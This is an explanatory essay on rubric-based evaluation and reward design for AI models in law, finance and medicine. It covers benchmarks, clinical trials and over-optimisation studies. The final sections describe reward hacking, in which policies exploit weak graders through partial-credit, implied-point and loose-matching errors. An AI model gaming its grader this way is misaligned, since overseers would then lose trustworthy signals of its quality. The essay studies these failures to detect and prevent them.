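*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 600 finance tasks and 500 law tasks written by 182 professionals. Most are questions that an expert or a client might ask a chatbot, so the benchmark tests advice more than finished documents. Each task has 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria, 19,356 in all. The task's writer first places each criterion on one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then gives it a whole-number weight between −10 and +10. A response's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

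The benchmark defines a critically important criterion as one that an answer must meet to address the request adequately, but the formula treats these criteria as ordinary points. One question, about keeping a bank liquid in a crisis, has at least four criteria worth 10, so an answer that misses one loses less than a quarter of the available points. Since 10 is the maximum, no author could weight the standstill clause heavily enough.

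Experts agreed more readily on what belongs in a rubric than on whether an answer met it. Independent experts accepted 93.9 per cent of the criteria as accurate and relevant, but when two experts marked answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.59. OpenAI's o4-mini became the grader after reaching a kappa of 0.60 with the experts, which is modest but about as high as the experts' agreement with each other.

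The best scores in November 2025 were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the hard subsets, made up of the tasks where the tested models did worst, the best scores were 0.39 and 0.37. Web search lowered some scores, including Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the hard finance tasks, which fell from 0.27 to 0.21. Akyürek and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to models relying on sources instead of giving a coherent answer.

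Developers have since replaced these models. Training on the rubrics can also raise scores quickly, as it did when Plesner and colleagues trained a small model on PRBench's finance tasks. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of professional skill if the model has trained on this kind of rubric.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) sets longer tasks, such as writing an investment memo on how a vaccine fund raises money in the bond market. Its 80 tasks are split equally between finance, consulting, chemistry and physics, and each took its writer 10 to 20 hours without help from language models. The task writers rated each criterion from 1 (additional) to 4 (critical), so a critical point counts only four times as much as an additional one. They then marked reports from three models, producing 7,347 verdicts.

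Two other experts in the same field re-marked 1,127 of those verdicts, and agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.91. The gap from PRBench's 0.59 is hard to explain, because both projects asked for yes-or-no criteria that a reader can apply without further information. Closer editing may partly explain it, since ProfBench's reviewers marked 41 per cent of criteria as needing improvement at some stage. A developer can't assume that agreement measured on one set of rubrics will hold for another.

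Wang and colleagues also measured whether graders favour particular models. For each of the three models, they calculated how far the grader's average verdict exceeded the experts', then took the difference between the highest and lowest results. GPT-4.1 scored all three about 5 points too high, so its bias was only 0.9 points and it would still rank them fairly. Llama 3.1 8B scored DeepSeek R1 6.1 points too high and OpenAI's o3 4.0 points too low, a bias of 10.1. Low bias on this measure is less reassuring for training, where every answer in a group comes from the same policy. A grader with no bias between models could still give a higher score to the more confident of two answers from the same model.

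GPT-5 had the best score in October 2025, at 65.9 per cent overall, with 80.0 in consulting and 63.7 in finance. Changing its verbosity setting from low to high nearly doubled the length of its reports and raised its score from 62.2 to 66.3. Only 3 per cent of the criteria concern style, so a manager might prefer the shorter report even though it scores lower.

### GDPval: choosing between finished documents

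*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) measures which of two finished deliverables a professional would prefer. Experts from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's deliverable, such as a spreadsheet, legal document or slide deck. At least three people reviewed every task.

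For a public set of 220 tasks, professionals in the same occupation read the request and files, then ranked unlabelled deliverables from models and a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. In the October 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best of any model, with graders judging 47.6 per cent of its deliverables at least as good as the human's. Claude stood out for layout and GPT-5 for accuracy. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when the researchers gave it a prompt that mostly told it to check its formatting, so the graders' preferences reflected presentation as well as substance.

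A win rate also counts every loss equally. A standstill agreement that fails to suspend the limitation period would count the same as a sound draft with too little detail. Other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables and rated about 3 per cent catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and another 26 per cent unfit for use. They considered roughly half acceptable but weaker than the human's, and preferred the model's version in 23 per cent of cases.

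Someone also has to find the bad deliverables. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than the experts, who needed 404 minutes on average. But reviewing a deliverable took 109 minutes, and GPT-5's work was better than the human's only 39 per cent of the time. If the expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task whenever it isn't good enough, the expected time is about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone. The calculation leaves out the harm from any catastrophic mistake the reviewer misses.

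OpenAI trained a grader to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 per cent. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for human graders, whom they still recommend. Systematic errors would make the grader riskier as a training reward than the 5-point gap suggests. For example, if it chose the better-looking deck whenever two were close in substance, a policy could raise its reward by learning only layout.

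### The Remote Labor Index: would the client accept it?

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Remote Labor Index* from 240 projects, most of them past jobs they bought from freelancers. Each project includes a brief, input files and the freelancer's finished work. Evaluators decide whether the AI's version satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The researchers first tried a rubric for each project but dropped this approach because work could meet the criteria and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

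The best system, Manus, passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. GPT-5 passed on 1.7 per cent, although professionals in GDPval had preferred its work to a human's 39 per cent of the time. Three differences help to explain the gap:

- **Kind of work.** The freelance projects include a lot of animation, architecture, video and product design. GDPval has more ordinary office documents, and report writing was among the few things that AI systems also did well in the Remote Labor Index.
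- **Size.** The freelance projects took people 28.9 hours on average, compared with about 7 for GDPval's tasks. In GDPval, too, models did worse on longer tasks.
- **Completeness.** A client can't use part of a project. Evaluators found missing or unfinished parts in 36 per cent of the AI deliverables and corrupted files in 18 per cent. One kind of failure was a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

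GDPval's tasks are more relevant to law and finance, but the Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring fitness for purpose. Its test accepts or rejects each deliverable as a whole, so a contract's good clauses can't make up for a missing one.

Evaluators agreed on 94.4 per cent of these verdicts, but two people who each accepted a random 2.5 per cent of projects would agree 95 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues did audit the apparent successes, which makes false acceptances less likely.

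Acceptance would also be a poor training reward for a weak model. If every attempt had a 2.5 per cent chance of acceptance, about two-thirds of GRPO groups of 16 attempts would contain no accepted work, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups. The researchers used comparisons between AI systems to detect progress on projects that none of them could finish. A developer could train on such comparisons, but the least bad draft would be rewarded even when all the drafts were unusable.

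### From 100 expert judgements to a dense reward

Bansal's team at Vanguard tried to obtain a more informative reward from a small amount of expert time. Their paper for ICAIF 2026, a conference on AI in finance, concerns the agent that rewrites users' questions as search queries. Experts graded 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 by whether the search results answered the question. They also scored each rewrite from 0 to 2 on four criteria, which became a rubric for a model to apply during training:

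$$R_{\text{expert}} = 0.35\,\frac{s_{\text{intent}}}{2} + 0.25\,\frac{s_{\text{entities}}}{2} + 0.25\,\frac{s_{\text{specificity}}}{2} + 0.15\,\frac{s_{\text{form}}}{2}$$

The criteria are whether the rewrite keeps the user's intent, keeps the important names and dates, is specific enough and is a clean query. A rewrite that gets full marks except for a 1 on specificity scores 0.875. The program combines this score with a retrieval score, which is higher when more of the top results contain the answer and when those results rank higher. If the retrieval score is 0.4 and has 70 per cent of the weight, the reward is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.875, or about 0.54.

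Before training, the researchers checked the rubric against the experts' grades, though they give no figure for how closely the two agreed. They then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Method | Answer in top three results | Groups with differing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% | n/a |
| Rewriting with examples, no training | 67.9% | n/a |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 68.0% | 6.5% |
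| Stepped retrieval reward | 68.5% | 17.5% |
| Dense retrieval reward | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Dense retrieval reward plus expert rubric | 73.6–74.0% | 44–45% |

The paper's headline gain of 6 points is over the pass-or-fail reward, which left rewritten questions scoring about 4 points below the originals. The gain over leaving the question alone is about 2 points, and 0.6 for the top ten results. The comparison with the pass-or-fail run also changes two things at once, because only the dense runs replaced groups whose rewards were all equal.

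The last two rows are a fairer test of the expert rubric. Adding it raised success by about 2 points, while the number of groups with a usable signal hardly changed. This suggests the experts' criteria improved what the model learned rather than how much. The result held at three rubric weights, but each version had only one training run.

The team trained and tested on Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions, rather than on financial documents. The retrieval score also depends on a known answer to each question, which an investor's question would usually lack. Two models that took no part in training rated the final answers slightly higher with the rubric (0.755) than without it (0.743), on a scale up to 1.

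Neither Bansal's team nor Plesner and colleagues had analysts or lawyers compare a model's work before and after training. The closest evidence comes from Goel and colleagues, whose experts preferred the trained model's plans, but those were plans for machine learning research.

### Edits, acceptance and results

A firm that already uses a model receives such judgements in its normal work. Partners correct drafts, clients accept or reject them, and deals succeed or fail. These signals seem to reflect fitness for purpose more closely than a rubric does, but each is hard to use as a reward.

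A supervisor's edits are the earliest feedback on a draft, often arriving within days. The amount she changes is a poor measure of the draft's quality because small edits can matter more than large ones. A partner might add 30 words to a standstill agreement so that it suspends the limitation period, and change 300 in a sound contract to match the firm's style. A reward for light editing would then favour the defective agreement. The supervisor also edits less when she is busy, so few edits don't necessarily mean a good draft. She could label each change as essential, useful or a matter of taste, but that takes more of the expert time the developer hoped to save.

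A client's acceptance of a draft is a simpler signal, but he may accept it because he trusts the firm or needs it that day. He is also unlikely to notice a missing clause. The evaluators in the Remote Labor Index could compare the AI's version with a professional's finished one, which a real client can't do. The firm also sends out only the drafts that a partner has approved, so clients' reactions provide no information about the drafts she rejected.

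The final result takes the longest to arrive and depends on much besides the document. The gap in the standstill agreement causes harm only if the talks fail and the contractor argues that the claim is too late. A valuation can even influence the sale price that seems to confirm it, because the seller uses it to set the asking price. Lawsuit outcomes are also a noisy measure of a memo's quality. If good memos led to victory in 60 per cent of cases and poor ones in 50 per cent, a developer would need about 385 finished cases of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

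All of these signals pose a further problem for GRPO, which compares several answers to the same request. If the model writes sixteen drafts of a standstill agreement, the firm sends the client only one, so nobody learns what would have happened with the other fifteen.

Much of this evidence is also confidential. A partner's edits reveal her advice, and giving them to an AI developer could breach her duty to the client or put legal privilege at risk. Documents about an unfinished deal can contain information that would move share prices. A developer could ask clients for permission, but those who agree may not be typical. For example, a company in a bitter dispute has little reason to share its drafts, even though it is where a bad draft could do the most harm.

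## Medicine: graded advice and what happens to patients

Medicine is a good field for comparing a proxy with the outcome it should predict. A clinic can phone its patients a week later and ask whether they feel better, while law firms seldom learn whether a memo helped the client.

Suppose a student at the cinema gets a sudden, very severe headache and asks a chatbot what to do. He may have a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. Researchers can judge the chatbot at four levels:

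| Level | A good result |
|---|---|
| Examination answer | The model picks the haemorrhage from a list of options |
| Graded response | Physicians, or a model applying their criteria, approve of its advice to go to hospital at once |
| User's decision | The student goes to hospital |
| Patient's health | He recovers |

Only examination answers and graded responses can be collected easily enough to use as training rewards. The student's decision and his health matter more, but researchers can observe them only after someone has used the model.

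### HealthBench

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 realistic health conversations that many medical training projects now use. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the company built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Physicians wrote the criteria for grading the model's reply to each conversation.

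Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026), and a grader decides separately whether the reply meets each one. The score for a conversation is the points earned divided by the maximum positive points, as in PRBench. The overall score is the average over all conversations, or zero if that average is negative.

Suppose the headache rubric gives 10 points for sending the student to hospital, 5 for explaining the danger and 5 for telling him not to drive, and deducts 10 for suggesting a rest in a dark room. A reply that explains the danger but suggests the rest, and does nothing else on the list, scores (5 − 10)/20, or −0.25. If the model scores 0.75 and 0.85 on two other conversations, its average across the three is 0.45. Someone who saw only the average could conclude that all three replies were mediocre,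 when two were good and one could have killed the student.

*Cura 1T* (2026) describes a similar problem in training a medical model. One round of training raised the model's score on a newer version of the test from 0.503 to 0.601, but in the conversations where the model got worse, its score fell by 0.252. The developers discarded that round despite the better average.

GPT-4.1 does the grading. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, its verdicts matched physicians' about as closely as physicians' verdicts matched each other. That level of agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if physicians often disagree.

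The Decoder also reports that physicians could improve replies from September 2024 models by editing them, while physicians who wrote replies without a model's help scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored those of physicians. These scores don't show that the models were better at medicine, because physicians rarely write long chat replies, and a short reply that gives the right advice can still miss many of the listed points.

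High examination scores don't guarantee high HealthBench scores. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from a team at the Korean internet company NAVER, found that Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5.6 Sol on MedXpertQA, a multiple-choice medical test, but scored far lower on HealthBench. Training can also raise one score while lowering the other. According to the report, rubric training in *ConRub-Med* raised a model's score on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, from 9.46 to 33.17 but lowered its MedXpertQA score from 22.41 to 17.55.

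### Length adjustment and newer scores

The original HealthBench formula does not penalize length. *Cura 1T* reports that its starting model lost points mainly by leaving out things the criteria required, and a model can often fix omissions by writing more.

OpenAI now reports scores adjusted for length, which takes points away from longer replies. According to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Hard* results page, the adjustment raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 31.1 to 33.1, with replies averaging 1,751 characters. KMed-31B, which NAVER trained partly on rubric scores, got 41.87 on HealthBench Hard, the highest of the models its developers compared. Those scores were not adjusted for length, so longer replies may account for part of KMed-31B's lead.

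A length penalty is also a proxy, since a long reply may contain padding or a necessary warning. *MDIA* (2026), which presents a competing medical system, argues that OpenAI should check its length adjustment with clinicians and exempt references that help a reader verify the answer.

The adjustment is part of the scoring for HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical tasks that OpenAI published in April 2026. About a third of its examples come from physicians who deliberately looked for models' weaknesses, and it over-represents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* gives these results:

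| Source of the replies | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

Running in a product for clinicians raised GPT-5.4's score by 11 points, more than twice its lead over the physicians when it ran alone. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, and *MDIA* criticises the company for publishing neither margins of error nor the individual replies. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 60.5, the highest of the three models on LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* page. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* says that GPT-5.5 Instant, which the company offers free, performs about as well as its frontier models on a combination of health tests.

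### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led experiment that measured what people decide after using a model. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including the student's headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

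The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two scenarios. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually an internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. For comparison, the researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
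|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Someone mentions one in the conversation | 66–73% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

Participants in the control group, who had no chatbot, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) as those who used a model. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time, but people who used them did so less than 44.2 per cent of the time, no better than the control group.

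Part of the loss occurred because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 per cent were correct, and users had to choose among them. Two people described the haemorrhage in very similar words, but a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

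Examination scores did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 examination questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the matching scenario right.

Language models that stood in for the participants did not reproduce their results. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, and they did well on different scenarios from people. Developers increasingly rely on simulated patients in training. NAVER's simulated users sometimes withhold details to teach KMed-31B to ask about missing information. This addresses a failure that Bean and colleagues observed, but only a test with people can show whether it works.

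The participants were not ill, and the study used 2024 models, so it can't measure how often today's chatbots mislead real patients. It also didn't test HealthBench scores. It does show that a model able to give the right answer can still fail to help its user reach it. A score for a single reply can't measure that failure.

### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, trained clinicians use an assistant called AI Consult. Clinical officers, who have three years of training followed by a year's internship, provide most of the care. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to review the medical record during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

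Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half of its clinicians access to the assistant. Physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from, and GPT-4.1 rated the records separately. The table shows how much less often errors occurred in the group with the assistant.

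| Type of error | Reduction, rated by physicians | Reduction, rated by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 46.5% |
| Tests and investigations | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% |

These are ratings of records. When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent in the group with the assistant said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had follow-up data for only 39 per cent of patients.

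Part of the improvement may come from longer notes rather than better care, since raters can only credit what clinicians write down. By the end, the typical clinical note was about 600 characters long in the group with the assistant and 490 in the group without it. The ratings were also noisy. When two physicians judged whether the same visit contained an error, their agreement had a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly better than that on errors in history-taking, so agreement between physicians can be a low standard to meet.

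Penda also coached clinicians to end fewer visits with an unresolved red alert, and the share of visits that ended this way fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent. The clinicians were in effect learning to satisfy one OpenAI model. Another OpenAI model then found larger improvements than physician raters did in three of the four categories. Korom and colleagues mention Goodhart's law as a possible explanation for this difference. Another is that the physicians' inconsistent ratings hid part of a real effect.

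Even patients' behaviour was an unreliable guide to the quality of care. When a physician judged that a patient had received inappropriate medicine, the patient was less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 per cent against 12.3 per cent). Korom and colleagues suggest that these patients felt they had got the treatment they wanted. A reward based on whether patients stay with a clinic could therefore encourage unnecessary prescriptions.

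OpenAI paid for that study and helped analyse it. The Gates Foundation funded a more rigorous trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenAI's only role was to give Penda computing credits and technical advice. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency care and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

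Family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and again preferred the care in the group with the assistant. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high as in the control group, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with the assistant and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the assistant multiplied the odds of failure by 0.77, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

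Better ratings may have had little effect because about 98 per cent of patients avoided treatment failure even without the assistant. Clinicians also followed the advice fully in only 19.5 per cent of cases, although experts judged 92 per cent of a sample of 1,000 red-alert recommendations mostly or definitely safe and appropriate.

### Rubric scores as surrogates

A developer can't assume that a gain in graded quality will bring a similar gain in health. In the Nairobi trial, physicians saw a clear improvement in quality, but the effect on patients was too small or too uncertain to detect. This is much less alarming than the heart-drug trial, where the surrogate improved and more patients died. The adjusted estimate in Nairobi points towards a benefit, so the ratings may be a useful surrogate with a weak link to outcomes.

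However, the Nairobi physicians rated a clinician's care, while HealthBench criteria are used to grade a chatbot's reply. OpenAI's account of the Penda study says its models' HealthBench performance doubled between GPT-4o and o3, but neither Nairobi study compared patients whose clinicians used GPT-4o with patients whose clinicians used o3. Measuring trial-level surrogacy would take many studies, and Penda provides two, from the same clinics with almost the same tool.

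These studies compared people who had a model with people who did not, and none of them randomised the training reward. Even if GPT-4o had clearly improved patients' health, the result would not have shown whether rubric scores, learned preferences or something else in its training caused the improvement.

### A trial of the reward

A direct test would compare models that differ only in their reward. The developer would train several copies of one model on the same conversations, with the same algorithm and for the same number of steps. Half the copies would learn from a rubric score and half from a plain 1-to-10 rating. Each reward would need more than one copy, because a training run can turn out well or badly by chance.

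The trial could start by randomly assigning people to a copy and giving them scenarios like those Bean and colleagues used. Detecting a rise in correct decisions from 44 to 49 per cent would take about 1,560 responses for each reward, at 80 per cent power and the usual significance level, and somewhat more because answers from the same person or copy may be similar. Bean and colleagues collected 2,400 responses in under eight weeks, so this part of the trial is practical.

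Researchers could then randomise clinicians to use one copy or another in the same interface. Because every clinician would have an assistant, they wouldn't know which group they were in, unlike the clinicians in the Nairobi trial. Researchers would record physicians' ratings, clinicians' decisions and treatment failures for the same patients. They could test Prentice's criterion by checking whether patients whose care was rated equally did equally well under both rewards.

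The main statistical obstacle is that treatment rarely fails. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 9,000 patients to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2 to 1 per cent, but two competent models are unlikely to differ by that much. With the same allowances for clustering and lost patients, detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent would take about 240,000 patients, or nearly six years at the Nairobi trial's rate of enrolment. If researchers instead recruited sicker patients, with a baseline failure rate of 10 per cent, they could detect the same relative improvement with about 45,000, though bad advice could also do these patients more harm.

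Randomising patients would be ethical only if experts were unsure which reward produced better care. Researchers would also have to screen out dangerous copies first, so they could learn little from the trial about rewards that often produce such copies. Patients would need to know that the clinic was comparing experimental versions of an AI assistant. An independent safety board should be able to stop the trial, as the board in Nairobi could.

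Keeping a clinician in charge would protect patients but hide differences between the models whenever the clinician ignored the advice. Letting patients use the models alone would show those differences more clearly, but nobody would be able to catch a mistake. The developer would also have to keep the models unchanged throughout the trial. The models would probably be obsolete by the end, although the comparison between the two rewards might still apply to newer ones.

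## What training does to a proxy

Comparing two rewards in real clinics would take years. Researchers have made faster progress on the narrower question of what happens to a proxy, and to the answers it scores, as a model keeps training on it.

Over-optimisation is continuing to train after increases in the proxy score stop improving target quality. A rubric can then fail in two ways. In grader exploitation, the policy gains reward because the grader marks criteria as met when the output does not meet them. In a specification gap, the rubric omits something that matters, so better grading can't fix the problem.

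The roof rubric gives 5 points for stating the limitation period, including the later start for hidden defects. Suppose a trained policy writes that "special timing rules may apply to some defects" and never says what they are. If the grader awards the 5 points anyway, the policy has exploited the grader. Another memo might earn every point fairly but also tell the company, wrongly, that the contractor's email is a binding admission of fault. The rubric doesn't mention the email, so even a perfect grader would give that memo full marks.

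A developer can tell the two problems apart by having the same memos marked in three ways. The figures here are invented:

| Who marks the memos | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Training grader, with the rubric | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Stronger grader, with the same rubric | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Lawyers, without the rubric | 6 out of 10 | 5 out of 10 |

The training grader's score rose by 0.40, but the stronger grader's score rose by only 0.22, so much of the difference is probably exploitation. The stronger grader's score also rose where the lawyers saw a decline, which suggests a specification gap.

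### A stand-in for true quality

The classic measurement of over-optimisation in reward models that learn from pairs of answers is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI needed a measure of true quality but could not afford enough human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and called its scores "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90 per cent of the labels, optimised policies against the smaller models' scores, and tracked how the gold score changed.

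They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases they measured the distance $d$ from the original policy as the square root of the KL divergence, the same measure of drift that appears in many training objectives. With the gold score set to zero at the start, the results fitted two curves:

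$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly the gold score first rises, and $\beta$ how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, best-of-n would peak at a distance of 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers.

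The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data raised the peak. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same distance.

One example in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Single questions are noisier than averages, but the gold model scored the pothole higher than the right answer, so it was a flawed measure of quality too.

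Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that human labels can also differ from what people want, because people sometimes choose an option that only appears to be right. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which human feedback trained a robotic hand to look as though it was grasping a ball. A developer who replaces the grader with hurried lawyers could likewise get memos that only look well researched.

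*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also describes methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the highest gold score a developer can reach grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 per cent. In some of their tests $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and again used a reward model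 in place of people.

### Gains that stronger graders reject

A rubric lists what the grader should look for, so it might be harder to exploit than a learned preference. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from *RubricHub*. In each field they trained one policy with a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT oss 120B.

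All the criteria in these datasets had positive weights, so the reward was simply the share of the rubric's weight that the grader awarded.

A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers with the same rubrics, but only for evaluation. The researchers calculated the reference reward in the same way, except that they counted a criterion as met only if all three models agreed it was.

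Every 25 training steps, the researchers compared the verdicts on 300 test prompts with those from the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_t} w_c\, r_c}{\sum_{c \in C_t} w_c}$$

Here $C_t$ contains every criterion, across all test prompts, that the training grader credits at check $t$ but did not credit at the previous check. The weight of criterion $c$ is $w_c$, and $r_c$ is 1 if all three panel members say the answer fails it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the grader newly credits a roof memo with the limitation period (5 points), the controlling case (3) and the advice to file (2), and the panel unanimously rejects only the first. The exploitation rate is then 5/10, or 50 per cent.

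With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader on medical prompts much as the smaller policy did.

A rate of 65 per cent doesn't mean that 65 per cent of the reward was false. The policy writes a new answer at each check, so some criteria change from unmet to met by chance, and these changes make up more of the new credit once real improvement stops. The reference reward for the medical policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, shows the same pattern:

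| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The weak grader's own score gave no warning of the decline, because it peaked at or near the end of training.

A routine comparison of the two graders with experts would hardly have predicted such different results. On older models' medical answers, the weak grader had a macro F1 of 76.3 against experts' verdicts, and the strong grader had 80.2. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so they matched experts only about as well as the strong grader did. Some of the 15 to 21 per cent of credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been correct.

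Mahmoud and colleagues had language models describe and sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. Nearly all fell into three groups of similar size:

| Grading error | Share | An example from the roof memo |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit for meeting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The memo gives the six-year period but not the later start |
| Treating an implied point as stated | 34.6% | The memo says the deadline is close but never recommends filing |
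| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The memo cites a case on building defects, but not the controlling one |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one. The mix of error types was almost the same for both graders and barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have found more errors of the same kinds to exploit rather than new kinds.

### The self-internalisation gap

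Running three expensive models at every check costs a lot, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated the average log-probability per token that the policy gives to those answers, once with the rubric in view and once without it. The self-internalisation gap is the average difference:

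$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

If the policy typically gives a token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is $\log 0.4 - \log 0.5$, or about −0.22. A gap closer to zero means the policy has learned to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

This is a sensible target because the policy could already follow a rubric. Before training, its medical answers earned a reference reward of 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions and 0.25 without it. During training with the weak grader, the reference reward for answers written without the rubric never rose above 0.38.

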